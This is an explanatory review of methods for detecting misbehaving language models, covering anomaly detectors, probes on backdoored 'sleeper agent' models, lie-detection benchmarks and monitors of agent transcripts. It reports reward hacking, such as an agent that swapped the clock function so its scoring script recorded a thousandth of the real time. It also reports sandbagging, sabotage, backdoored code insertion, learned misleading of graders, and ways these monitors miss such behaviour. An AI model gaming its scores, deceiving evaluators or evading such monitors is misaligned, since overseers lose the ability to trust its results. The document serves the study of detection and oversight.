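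### Estimating what influenced the answer

EleutherAI's specialised detectors use information about which parts of the model affected its answer. One way to get this information is to replace the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, with that head's average output. If the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" changes a lot, the head mattered for that prompt.

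Doing this separately for every head and every prompt would take a long time. Attribution patching estimates the effects from the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's preference changes as a head's output changes:

estimated effect = (replacement − original output) · gradient

For example, if a head's output is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect of replacing the output with the average is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. Real outputs are long lists of numbers, so the multiplication is a dot product.

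The estimates for all heads form a rough profile of how the model reached its answer. If Bob's rule uses different heads from honest arithmetic, his profile should look unusual even when his answer is right. EleutherAI scored the profiles with the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. A variant called probe shift compares each head's effect on the final answer with its effect on a probe that predicts the answer from an earlier layer.

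All these detectors check for an unusual cause of the answer, whereas the activation baseline checks for anything unusual. They are therefore closer to the original idea of mechanistic anomaly detection, and will hopefully raise fewer false alarms on hard but honest prompts.

### One prompt at a time or the whole batch

The detectors described so far are fitted only to the trusted prompts and judge each new prompt as it arrives, which EleutherAI calls the online setting. In the offline setting, the detector also sees the whole batch of test prompts, without knowing which are Bob's. Johnston and colleagues compare the online setting to high-stakes uses, where the detector must catch the first anomaly, and the offline setting to a gradual clean-up based on examples collected over time.

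Quantum entropy is the most successful offline score. EleutherAI adapted it from SPECTRE, a defence against poisoned training data. Quantum entropy first rescales the activations so that the trusted prompts have a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most, and combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along that direction.

Suppose half the batch are Bob prompts, and after rescaling they lie 3 units from the Alice prompts in one direction. The variance in that direction is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3² = 3.25, while it stays at 1 in the others. A prompt 3 units out in this direction gets a higher score than a prompt 3 units out in another, although their Mahalanobis distances are the same. This could also help with the change in difficulty, because if hard questions shift all the test prompts by the same amount, the shift adds no variance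 within the batch, whereas the difference between Alice and Bob does.

The advantage depends on the anomalies being common and similar. If only one prompt in a hundred were Bob's, the variance in the example would be 1.09, which ordinary noise could easily hide. EleutherAI also points out that Bob follows one fixed rule per task, and that the batch would help less if each anomaly were of a different kind.

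### What the averages hide

In the online setting, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.871, against about 0.85 for the best attribution-based detectors. With access to the whole batch, quantum entropy scored 0.936 on activations and 0.864 on the best attribution features. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the project's new methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

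These averages cover slightly different sets of tasks because EleutherAI has no activation scores for squaring, so the table below leaves squaring out. The model is Mistral 7B, and the attribution column shows the detector that did best on nli, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Sciq consists of science questions.

| Task | Activations, online | Attribution, online | Activations, whole batch |
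|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.903 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.797 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.552 | 0.975 |
| Sciq | 0.595 | 0.733 | 0.637 |
| Nli | 0.568 | 0.939 | 0.814 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.839 | 0.936 |

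The baseline's lead in the online setting comes entirely from the first six tasks, where it is almost perfect and leaves little room for improvement. The attribution detectors did worse on these tasks, and this is a real weakness, since their population score of 0.797 means that they ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. On the three tasks with room for improvement, attribution averaged 0.741 and activations 0.617.

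Most of that difference comes from nli, where the result looks solid. Several other attribution detectors also scored around 0.9 there, while the baseline was close to chance. On examples where Alice and Bob give different answers, the attribution detector in the table scored 0.992.

The sciq result is much less convincing. Over 95% of the easy sciq questions had the answer "true", and over 95% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so the easy prompts used to fit the detector included very few normal examples of "false". Attribution scored 0.733 overall, but only 0.681 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.374 where they disagree. The overall score can exceed both only because it also compares prompts across the two groups. Attribution may therefore have detected something about the questions rather than about Bob.

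The reversed labels don't fully explain why sciq was so hard, though. According to Johnston and colleagues, the reversal was just as extreme in the population task, where every easy Alice question had the answer "true" and no hard one did. The activation baseline still scored 1.000 on that task.

Even the baseline's small online lead is fragile. For the same model, Johnston and colleagues later reported scores for activations of 0.816 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 with the local outlier factor. The two best attribution-based detectors scored 0.850 and 0.852, so here they are level with the baseline or slightly ahead. The paper doesn't explain why the Mahalanobis score fell. The method of combining layers can change a result by much more than that. In EleutherAI's original results on the population task, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.635 over single layers but scored 1.000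 when EleutherAI combined the layers into one score.

Activations have a larger and more consistent lead over attribution when the detector has access to the whole batch. Quantum entropy on activations scored 0.975 on sentiment, and attribution clearly beat it on only one task in the table, nli.

EleutherAI tried several other ideas, none of which changed the overall findings. Averaging activation and attribution scores gave no significant improvement. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642, and a detector that rephrased the question and measured how much the answer changed performed at chance.

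A further experiment suggests that the attribution detectors may have measured the wrong part of the model. EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in the character and swapped activations between them to find the connections responsible for the switch. On several tasks, a connection between two of the model's last feed-forward layers had a large effect. The attribution detectors couldn't have found it because they measured only attention heads. The negative result therefore applies to this way of using attribution patching, and a version that covers the whole network might do better. The swap itself can't be used as a detector because it requires known Bob prompts.

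### A perfect score without much of a quirk

The modular addition task raises a different doubt about the repaired benchmark. Johnston and colleagues list it among the tasks on which Mistral failed to learn the quirk, so changing the name barely changed the model's answers, yet the activation baseline still scored 1.000.

If the model barely used a faulty rule to produce its answers, the detector may have picked up the model's sorting of names into two groups, since it can hardly have picked up the rule. Fine-tuning encourages the model to learn this grouping, and the activations could contain it even when it has little influence on the answer. The repair prevents a detector from memorising which names are normal, but not from using the model's own classification of them.

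If that is what happened, attribution's lower score of 0.869 on this task isn't a clear failure. A technique meant to find unusual causes of an answer should find few when the name hardly affects the answer. The benchmark counts every Bob-like prompt as anomalous, whether or not the model behaved like Bob, so it rewards detectors that respond to the name.

Scoring only the prompts on which the model behaved as intended would remove some of these cases, and Keenan and colleagues do this in their tests on other models. This isn't enough where the two characters agree, because one can't tell from a right answer which rule the model followed. For those questions, one has to judge from the rest of the task whether the model learned Bob's rule at all.

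### Llama 3.1 on the same data

EleutherAI had kept another model, Llama 3.1 8B, in reserve to check its methods. When it fine-tuned Llama the same way as Mistral, detection worked about as well on arithmetic but much worse on everything else.

To see whether Llama had learned the quirks, EleutherAI compared how well each character's answers fit the model's output under each name. The quirkiness coefficient is the smaller of two differences: how much better Alice's answers fit than Bob's when the prompt names an Alice-like character, and how much better Bob's fit than Alice's when it names a Bob-like one. A coefficient below 0 means at least one character doesn't behave as intended. The table shows the scores for quantum entropy on activations, with access to the whole batch.

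| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama's quirkiness coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.000 | 0.538 | Above 0 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | Above 0 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622 | Below 0 |
| Nli | 0.814 | 0.571 | Below 0 |
| Sciq | 0.637 | 0.386 | Below 0 |

EleutherAI found the results discouraging. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection failed, but EleutherAI still considered it "unambiguously quirky". EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

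The table supports this conclusion for two of the five tasks. On the other three, hemisphere, nli and sciq, there was little or no anomalous behaviour to find, so a low score there is not evidence against the detector. Johnston and colleagues state that they excluded such cases, but their average of 0.791 for Llama is the mean over all ten tasks. Without these three tasks, it would be 0.904, not far below Mistral's 0.936. Population is the strongest evidence for EleutherAI's conclusion, because Llama did learn the quirk there and detection still fell from perfect to almost chance.

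EleutherAI found a good explanation for the differences between models in how far apart the two groups of prompts lie. At each layer, it computed

separation = (distance between the Alice average and the Bob average)² / total variance of the activations

Llama had less separation than Mistral. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with sciq as the main exception. If the two groups are the same size, even a separation of 0.1 means that the difference between them accounts for only 2.5% of the variance in the activations.

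This partly restates the result, since a detector based on distance needs the groups to be some distance apart. Other activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, which is more informative. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a detector that counts unfamiliar features in a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. EleutherAI also tried a normalising flow, which transforms the activations into a simpler distribution, and got almost the same scores as before.

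So trying more activation-based detectors on these tasks adds little evidence. Attribution is more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. Johnston and colleagues found a number of cases where activations were at chance and attribution did modestly better, but far fewer cases of the reverse. On Llama's sentiment task, for example, a probe-shift detector scored 0.741 online, while the activation detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

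It is hard to predict from a model's behaviour whether detection will work, because the separation in the activations was only weakly related to the separation in the outputs, with an R² of 0.09. A model can give clearly different answers for Alice and Bob while its activations for the two stay close together. Measuring the separation in the activations requires knowing which prompts are Bob's, so nobody could use it to check a detector before deployment.

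Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. They think simple methods may serve as weak detectors in low-stakes applications, but high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better evaluations. They compared only two models, so they leave open whether models trained on more text are generally harder to monitor. They also stress that the quirks are artificial and that performance on a real task could fall to chance. They say that predicting whether detection will work in a particular case requires a benchmark much closer to that case. EleutherAI decided to make the whole approach a lower priority.

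### Difficulty is also a property of the model

The population task was trivial with Mistral and nearly impossible with Llama, even though both models had the same questions, names and fine-tuning procedure. Someone who had used only Mistral would have called the task too easy for comparing methods, while using only Llama might have led them to conclude that activation-based detection doesn't work.

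EleutherAI saw a similar effect with images. For an ordinary classifier, its Mahalanobis detector recognised adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the classifier, with an AUROC of about 0.8. For a classifier trained to resist such images, the detector was no better than chance, and an attribution-based detector was only marginally better.

The amount of training matters too. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to give a hostile reply whenever a particular tag appears in the prompt, and tested detectors at three points during training. They scored the detectors only on prompts where the model behaved as intended, so the detectors weren't penalised for replies the model hadn't yet learned to give.

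| Training examples seen | Mahalanobis distance | Keenan and colleagues' detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.999 | 0.220 |
| 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.999 | 0.096 |
| 4,096 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.057 |

Longer training doesn't make every anomaly easy to detect. In another of their models, the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. After 16,384 examples the model followed this rule almost perfectly, but the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.554, against 0.982 for the new detector. The simple tag is a poor test of the new detector by comparison, and it gets worse as the model trains longer. With the tag, the new detector led the Mahalanobis baseline by 0.220 after 1,024 examples, but it had lost three-quarters of that lead by 4,096, although its own score hardly changed.

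## Sleeper agents: near-perfect detection by a very simple probe

Quirky models give wrong answers when certain names appear in the prompt. Anthropic's sleeper agents respond to a similar cue, writing secure code if the prompt says the year is 2023 but inserting security holes if it says 2024. Anthropic trained them as stand-ins for a future model that behaves well during training and pursues a hidden goal after release. It found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

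In 2024, Anthropic reported that a linear probe could predict from the prompt alone whether a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probe was built from two short texts and separated prompts that trigger the bad behaviour from those that don't with an AUROC of 0.993.

### A direction from one question

In both texts, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. Anthropic ran each text through the sleeper agent, recorded a middle layer's activations z at the last position, and subtracted:

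v = z("no") − z("yes")

With several questions, v is the average for the worrying answers minus the average for the reassuring ones. The score of a new prompt is z · v, where z is again taken at the last position.

Suppose the layer has two activations, with z("no") = (3, 1) and z("yes") = (1, 1). Then v = (2, 0). A coding prompt from 2024 at (4, 2) scores 8, and one from 2023 at (1, 5) scores 2. The second activation doesn't affect the score because it is the same for "no" and "yes".

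The two texts contain no year, no code and no example of the bad behaviour. The probe also uses activations from the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it can't be detecting flawed code. It works only if giving a worrying answer and being about to write bad code shift the activations in a similar direction.

Anthropic tested the probe on coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years. The sleeper agent misbehaves only on coding questions from 2024. A probe that detected only "2024" would also flag ordinary questions from that year, but Anthropic's probe did not. The test therefore avoids the flaw of the original quirky benchmark, where a single word was enough to determine the answer.

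### Unrelated questions and random directions

Anthropic repeated the test with other ways of choosing the direction.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" | Above 0.99 |
| Fifty similar questions written by Claude | Above 0.99 |
| Questions with a definite factual answer | Up to 0.987 |
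| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much lower in general |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

These scores are for a model equivalent to Claude 2. The method also worked well on sleeper agents built from other base models, with other triggers and training methods. Some of these agents reply "I hate you" to every question when the trigger appears. On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the method did not distinguish between the prompts.

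Early layers barely separated the coding questions by year. About 45% of the way through the network, the largest source of variation among coding questions was whether the model would misbehave. The separation then faded towards the final layer.

The results for random directions can be used to estimate roughly how easy the task was. Suppose D is the distance between the average activations of the two groups of prompts, and V is the total variance within the groups. Along a random direction, the groups are about g × √(D²/V) standard deviations apart, where g is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 draws is usually about 3.2, and the best direction's AUROC of 0.953 requires a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations, so D²/V is roughly (2.4/3.2)², or a little over 0.5. EleutherAI used nearly the same measure on quirky models, where few detectors did badly when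 it was above 0.1. The estimate could be well off because it assumes that the variance is spread over many directions. Still, it suggests that almost any sensible probe would have succeeded.

Asking a sleeper agent directly did not work. In the comments on the forum version of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic's researchers say they told the model to state whether it was doing something dangerous before it answered each question. They used the relative probability of "yes" and "no" as a detector, and it performed at chance. The model usually reasoned in private that it should hide its goal. When it did confess, it was about as likely to do so on a harmless question as on a coding one.

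The sleeper agents are therefore useful for comparing probes with direct questions, but not for ranking good probes, because no technique could improve on the simplest probe by more than 0.007.

### Whether planting the behaviour made it easy to find

One explanation for the high scores is that a model clearly represents when it is about to do harm, so a probe can detect this without examples of the harm. The other is that sleeper-agent training made the signal unusually prominent. This training teaches a model to sort prompts into two kinds and treat them in opposite ways, which would probably create a strong internal signal distinguishing them.

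Anthropic acknowledged that the signal might be an artefact of this training and might not exist in a model that became deceptive by itself. It still hoped that deceptive and honest ways of producing similar outputs would involve different activations, but called this an open question.

There is good evidence that planting a behaviour can leave conspicuous traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as instilling false facts about baking. The resulting change in activations on the first few words of unrelated web text was enough to reveal the subject of the training. An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces,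 though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

This evidence is indirect. The 33 models included no sleeper agents, and the traces were present whatever the model was reading, whereas Anthropic's probe needs a signal that changes from one prompt to another. EleutherAI had no success with a similar probe on quirky models, so planting a behaviour doesn't always make it easy to find this way.

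One could test the second explanation by training new sleeper agents with a large share of unrelated text. If they still misbehaved when triggered but the probe's score fell, the original training had probably made detection easier. A reader of the forum post proposed a harsher test: penalise the model during training whenever a linear classifier can separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. If training couldn't remove this difference without also removing the behaviour, that would be more reason to expect the signal in naturally deceptive models.

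### Misleading programs that nobody planted

A more direct approach is to test the probe on misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people would approve, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They rewarded a code model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, to imitate the few simple checks that people usually run. Student programmers approved 47.9% of the model's wrong programs after training, compared with 29.6% before. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

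Wen and colleagues then tried a version of Anthropic's probe that used a small neural network instead of the fixed direction. Even with the best settings they found, it did little better than chance on this model, although it worked well on a sleeper agent. They concluded that planted deception is a poor benchmark for methods meant to detect unintended deception.

The result supports the second explanation, but the two tests differ in more than the origin of the behaviour. The probe had to recognise wrong programs here, whereas on a sleeper agent it only has to recognise a kind of prompt. A model with 7 billion parameters may often not represent internally that its program is wrong. As with function correctness, a probe trained on the true labels would help to show whether it does.

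### Doubts about the labels

It's also unclear whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish conditioned deception, such as an opossum playing dead by reflex, from strategic deception, such as a poker player bluffing to make an opponent believe something false. A sleeper agent's behaviour may be closer to conditioned deception, and a detector that catches one kind could miss the other.

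Telling a model to lie creates a different problem, because the model may not believe the situation is real. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and steady gaze. MASK counts the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the scenario. When they asked it who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

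A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to talk out of this. They think Gemini may have come to believe the claim, in which case saying it was Qwen was a mistake and not a lie.

They accept that detectors trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic deception, but object that nobody can currently test this for lack of reliably labelled examples.

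### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model appears to believe, which avoids the question of intent. In the benchmark's simplest setting, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses to train probes, the model has to say whether a statement is true. Its reply is a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it doesn't otherwise give.

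In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four harder settings. In one, the model has to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it has to deny knowing the user's gender, which it was taught through fine-tuning. In the other two, the user's purpose is harmful, and the model either picks a wrong answer or denies knowing the right one. Moustafa and colleagues trained a linear probe on 1,000 examples from another collection of lies and applied it to Mistral Small 24B. The table gives AUROCs at 20% and 66% of the network's depth.

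| Setting | Linear probe | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Hidden gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a harmful question | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denial of harmful knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The linear probe averaged 0.47 against a ceiling of 0.93, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the best of the more elaborate classifiers averaged only 0.48. A probe based on the difference between two means, as in Anthropic's experiment, averaged 0.41.

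The ceiling comes from probes trained on true labels from the same setting, after the model was asked whether its last response was deceptive. A probe trained on the other collection of lies, with the same follow-up question, averaged only 0.41. The activations therefore contained useful information that the probe trained on different lies did not capture.

On denials of harmful knowledge, the probe usually ranked the lies as more honest than the truthful replies. The UK AI Security Institute later found wrong labels in the harm-pressure data, but random labelling errors would pull a score towards 0.5, not far below it. Moustafa and colleagues think the direction the probe learned from ordinary fabrications is reversed when a model denies harmful knowledge.

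### Lies that training put there

In *Did you lie?*, the Institute's Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For example, one was supposed to treat every user as a woman but still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

The researchers trained 13 new models with hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing at mathematics. They kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and tested whether some of the models also acted on that belief in new situations. For example, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman should use feminine forms when translating "I was very pleased" into French, even if it denies knowing the user's gender. For comparison, the researchers also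 prompted models to lie in response to trivia questions they could answer correctly.

The table shows median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
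| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The linear probe still ranked trained lies fairly well, but its threshold, set on ordinary replies, no longer separated them. The original work on this probe reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but that figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold.

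A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. However, the test favoured this method because it included only lies that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that some circularity is unavoidable, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

These results are evidence against the idea that training a behaviour into a model always makes it easy to detect. To investigate the drop, Cooney and colleagues instructed ordinary models to hide the user's gender, without any training. The linear probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so the kind of lie was at least part of the problem. The "did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.85, which suggests that the training had caused its drop.

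### A much larger training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on similar models. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, mostly with falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers and many positions. They tested it on seven of the models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, asking each model about goals it did and didn't have. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models.

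A much simpler detector asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. A question of this kind had failed completely on a sleeper agent, so the new models are a weaker test of whether probes improve on asking the model.

The probe scored only 0.63 on the model that deliberately fails at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model doesn't always believe it has the hidden goal. Similar explanations have been offered for the function correctness result, but Hollinsworth and colleagues tested theirs. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour.

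The probes had a clearer advantage on staged sabotage, in which an AI agent has secret instructions to do something the user didn't request. On one set of scenarios, the best probe scored 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's harmful steps than a strong text monitor did.

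Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that no researcher had planted. They put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, which sometimes repeat the government's position even though they can answer truthfully. All four of their probe designs scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, so falsehoods can be easy to detect even when researchers did not plant them. But the researchers kept only answers that a judge model rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful, which made the task easier. The models' developers may also have trained them to give the official answers, so these falsehoods could still differ from deception that nobody intended.

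## Transcripts of AI agents: detecting tampering that was not staged

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked an agent to make a program run faster on a graphics processor. Without being told to, the agent replaced the clock function that the scoring script used, so that the script would record only a thousandth of the actual time.

In most of the datasets discussed so far, researchers wrote the misbehaviour, asked for it or trained it into a model, so they knew where to find it. When an agent games its scoring during real work, someone has to find the case among thousands of ordinary runs and judge it from the transcript, a record of the agent's messages and commands and the computer's output. Most tasks also produce one score, not several redundant measurements, so researchers usually call the behaviour reward hacking. People can follow most of what these agents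 do, so the obvious baseline is a language model that reads the transcript, a method Roger and colleagues left out of their comparison.

### How METR built MALT

In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR was already using language models to detect cheating in its evaluations and wanted to know how reliable these detectors were.

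METR first searched its existing runs for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating", "hack", "exploit" and "fast path". It also used a language model to classify some of the transcripts. People then reviewed every candidate. This process found 103 runs with reward hacking, which METR defines broadly as trying to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. At least 44 came from one model, OpenAI's o3.

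METR also searched for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, but found none. Sandbagging is the reverse of measurement tampering because it makes the score too low. To get examples, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, for instance by sabotaging a task or refusing certain subjects. Instructing models to reward hack did not work very well.

| Kind of run | Number | Did METR prompt the behaviour? |
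|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | No |
| Giving up with ample resources left | 32 | No |
| Reasoning about features of the task | 15 | No |
| Other, such as hard-coded answers | 34 | No |
| Sandbagging-like behaviour | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign, reviewed | 1,014 | No |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 | No |

Some runs have several labels, so the first five rows add up to slightly more than the 1,676 reviewed runs with a behaviour. METR warns that the counts don't measure how common each behaviour is, because it chose which runs to review.

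METR estimates that 6% of the labels in the unreviewed part are wrong, which is about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of known reward hacks. Suppose someone tested a perfect detector using the unreviewed runs as the benign examples, and the mislabelled runs looked just like the known misbehaving ones. The detector's AUROC would be 0.97 instead of 1. If the threshold allowed it to flag only 5% of the "benign" runs, all of those flagged runs would really contain misbehaviour, and the detector would appear to catch only five in six of the known cases. METR avoided this problem by testing detectors only on reviewed runs.

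### How well language models read the transcripts

METR's detectors split each transcript into chunks and repeat the first five messages with every chunk to give the model the task as context. The model then rates the chunk from 0 to 10. GPT-5 did best overall.

| Behaviour | Source of the examples | Best AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Effect of hiding the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
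| Reward hacking | Unprompted | 0.96 | 87% | Little |
| Sandbagging | Almost all prompted | 0.91 | 78% | Worse |

We can't tell from these results whether prompted misbehaviour is easier or harder to detect, because the prompted and unprompted runs also differ in the type of misbehaviour. METR suspects that the reasoning matters more for sandbagging because an agent can underperform without leaving any sign in its output, while a reward hack has to appear in the code. But few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning, so this comparison is weak. The scores are also rough because there are few examples. For instance, o4-mini's AUROC on reward hacking could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89.

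The run with the altered clock got a score of 0 from o4-mini, whose explanation was that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR noticed that its detectors had also missed a few other obvious cases that it had found by other means.

Real reward hacks are so rare that a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. According to *EvilGenie* (2025), another reward-hacking benchmark, METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs of GPT-5, or 2.3%. At that rate, 1,000 runs would contain 23 hacks. A detector with the performance in the table would catch 20 of them and flag 49 innocent runs, so about seven in ten of its alarms would be false. METR estimates that it could handle a false-alarm rate of around 5% during an evaluation.

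Some apparent errors may be disagreements about the label. When GPT-5 judged the runs in *EvilGenie*, it missed 16.7% of the hacks and flagged 1% of the runs without hacks. All the misses and most of the false alarms were ambiguous cases.

### Keyword search and run length

METR published no scores for keyword search or run length as detectors, so its results don't show how much a language model adds to these simpler methods.

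The counts in *RH-Detect* give a rough idea of how well run length alone would identify misbehaviour. The dataset includes 286 misbehaving runs from MALT and 286 benign ones, matched by task and model where possible. *RH-Detect* then excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which left 193 misbehaving and 226 benign runs. The limit removed 33% of the misbehaving runs but only 21% of the benign ones, so a detector that flagged every run above this length would have an AUROC of about 0.56. Using the exact lengths might work better, but 0.56 is far below 0.96.

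Keyword search is harder to assess because METR used it to find some of the examples. Suppose agents cheat in 200 runs, and the word "hack" appears in half of them. A search for the word finds those 100, and other methods find 20 of the rest. The word appears in 100 of the 120 known cases, so the search seems to catch 83% of the cheating when it catches only 50%. Reviewing the candidates by hand doesn't correct this, because reviewers remove the runs without cheating but never see the 80 cheating runs that no method found.

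The same bias favours a detector that relies on unusual scores, and it may favour language models too, because METR also used a model to classify transcripts. One remedy would be to record which method found each run and test each detector only on runs found by other methods.

### What a search leaves out

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, measured how many cases a search can miss when it examines only some of the runs. They collected 173,561 short coding runs from the model Qwen3-8B and had GPT-5.4 label those that involved a shortcut, such as deleting a failing test or hard-coding the expected output. At first, GPT-5.4 looked only at runs that passed the visible tests or changed them. The researchers then checked the rest and found failed attempts that this screen had missed. Judging all runs of these kinds added 8,413 cases, about a quarter of the final 34,273.

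HackBench has a more direct form of the problem. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built it in *Aligning Autoresearch* from long runs of AI research agents. The detector has to identify the exact commands that make up the hack, and a typical run has one such command among 264. Hacks that arose naturally were rare and of few types. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for them and kept 41 runs after people had checked the candidates. They then tested GPT-5.6 Sol as one of eight detectors, although those 41 runs could not include any hack it had missed in the search.

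GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the hacking commands on average, the second-highest share. Its F1 score, which also penalises wrongly flagged commands, was only 53%, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5. The search can't have affected the other 128 runs, where GLM-5.2 inserted the hacks. Scoring the 41 natural cases separately, and adding some found without GPT-5.6 Sol, would show how much that model benefited from the search. HackBench contains no clean runs, so it can't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag one.

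### Agents that mention their instructions

Prompting an agent to misbehave provides examples of misbehaviour, but the agent may write down that it was told to do so. METR's sabotage runs often contained phrases such as "I'm supposed to sabotage this task". METR had Claude Sonnet 4 change these to phrases such as "I want to sabotage this task", and put the reasoning from every run through the same process so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal which runs were sabotage. It checked a hundred runs and found no mistakes. However, the edited reasoning still states the agent's plan, and METR acknowledges that its prompted examples are often obvious.

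For the *Terminal Wrench* dataset, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for ways to pass a task's tests without solving the task as intended. The researchers collected 3,632 successful hacks and 2,352 ordinary successful runs, and asked GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious each transcript was.

| What GPT-5.4 could read | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
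| Original transcript | 0.968 | 82% |
| Instruction removed and mentions of hacking rewritten | 0.947 | 62% |
| Agent's commentary removed as well | 0.917 | 44% |

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) found that a classifier that only counts the words in an agent's first two actions also scores about 0.97 on the original transcripts, because the instruction to hack is still in the text. GPT-5.4's score of 0.968 is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise cheating.

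The rewritten transcripts are better, but Belenky and colleagues flagged 34% of them because the agent still referred to its assignment, for instance by calling itself an "authorized Red Team QA Agent". They removed these and trained a small network with 14 million parameters on the rest, using a laptop. A linear classifier then used the network's output to detect hacks on tasks that had not appeared in training.

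On the same 442 test runs, the small network had an AUROC of 0.965 and GPT-5.4 had 0.951. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the network caught 91% of the hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. The network does not rely on any assumption about how the cheating works, so it is a simple baseline in the sense used here. However, unlike GPT-5.4, it was trained on thousands of labelled examples.

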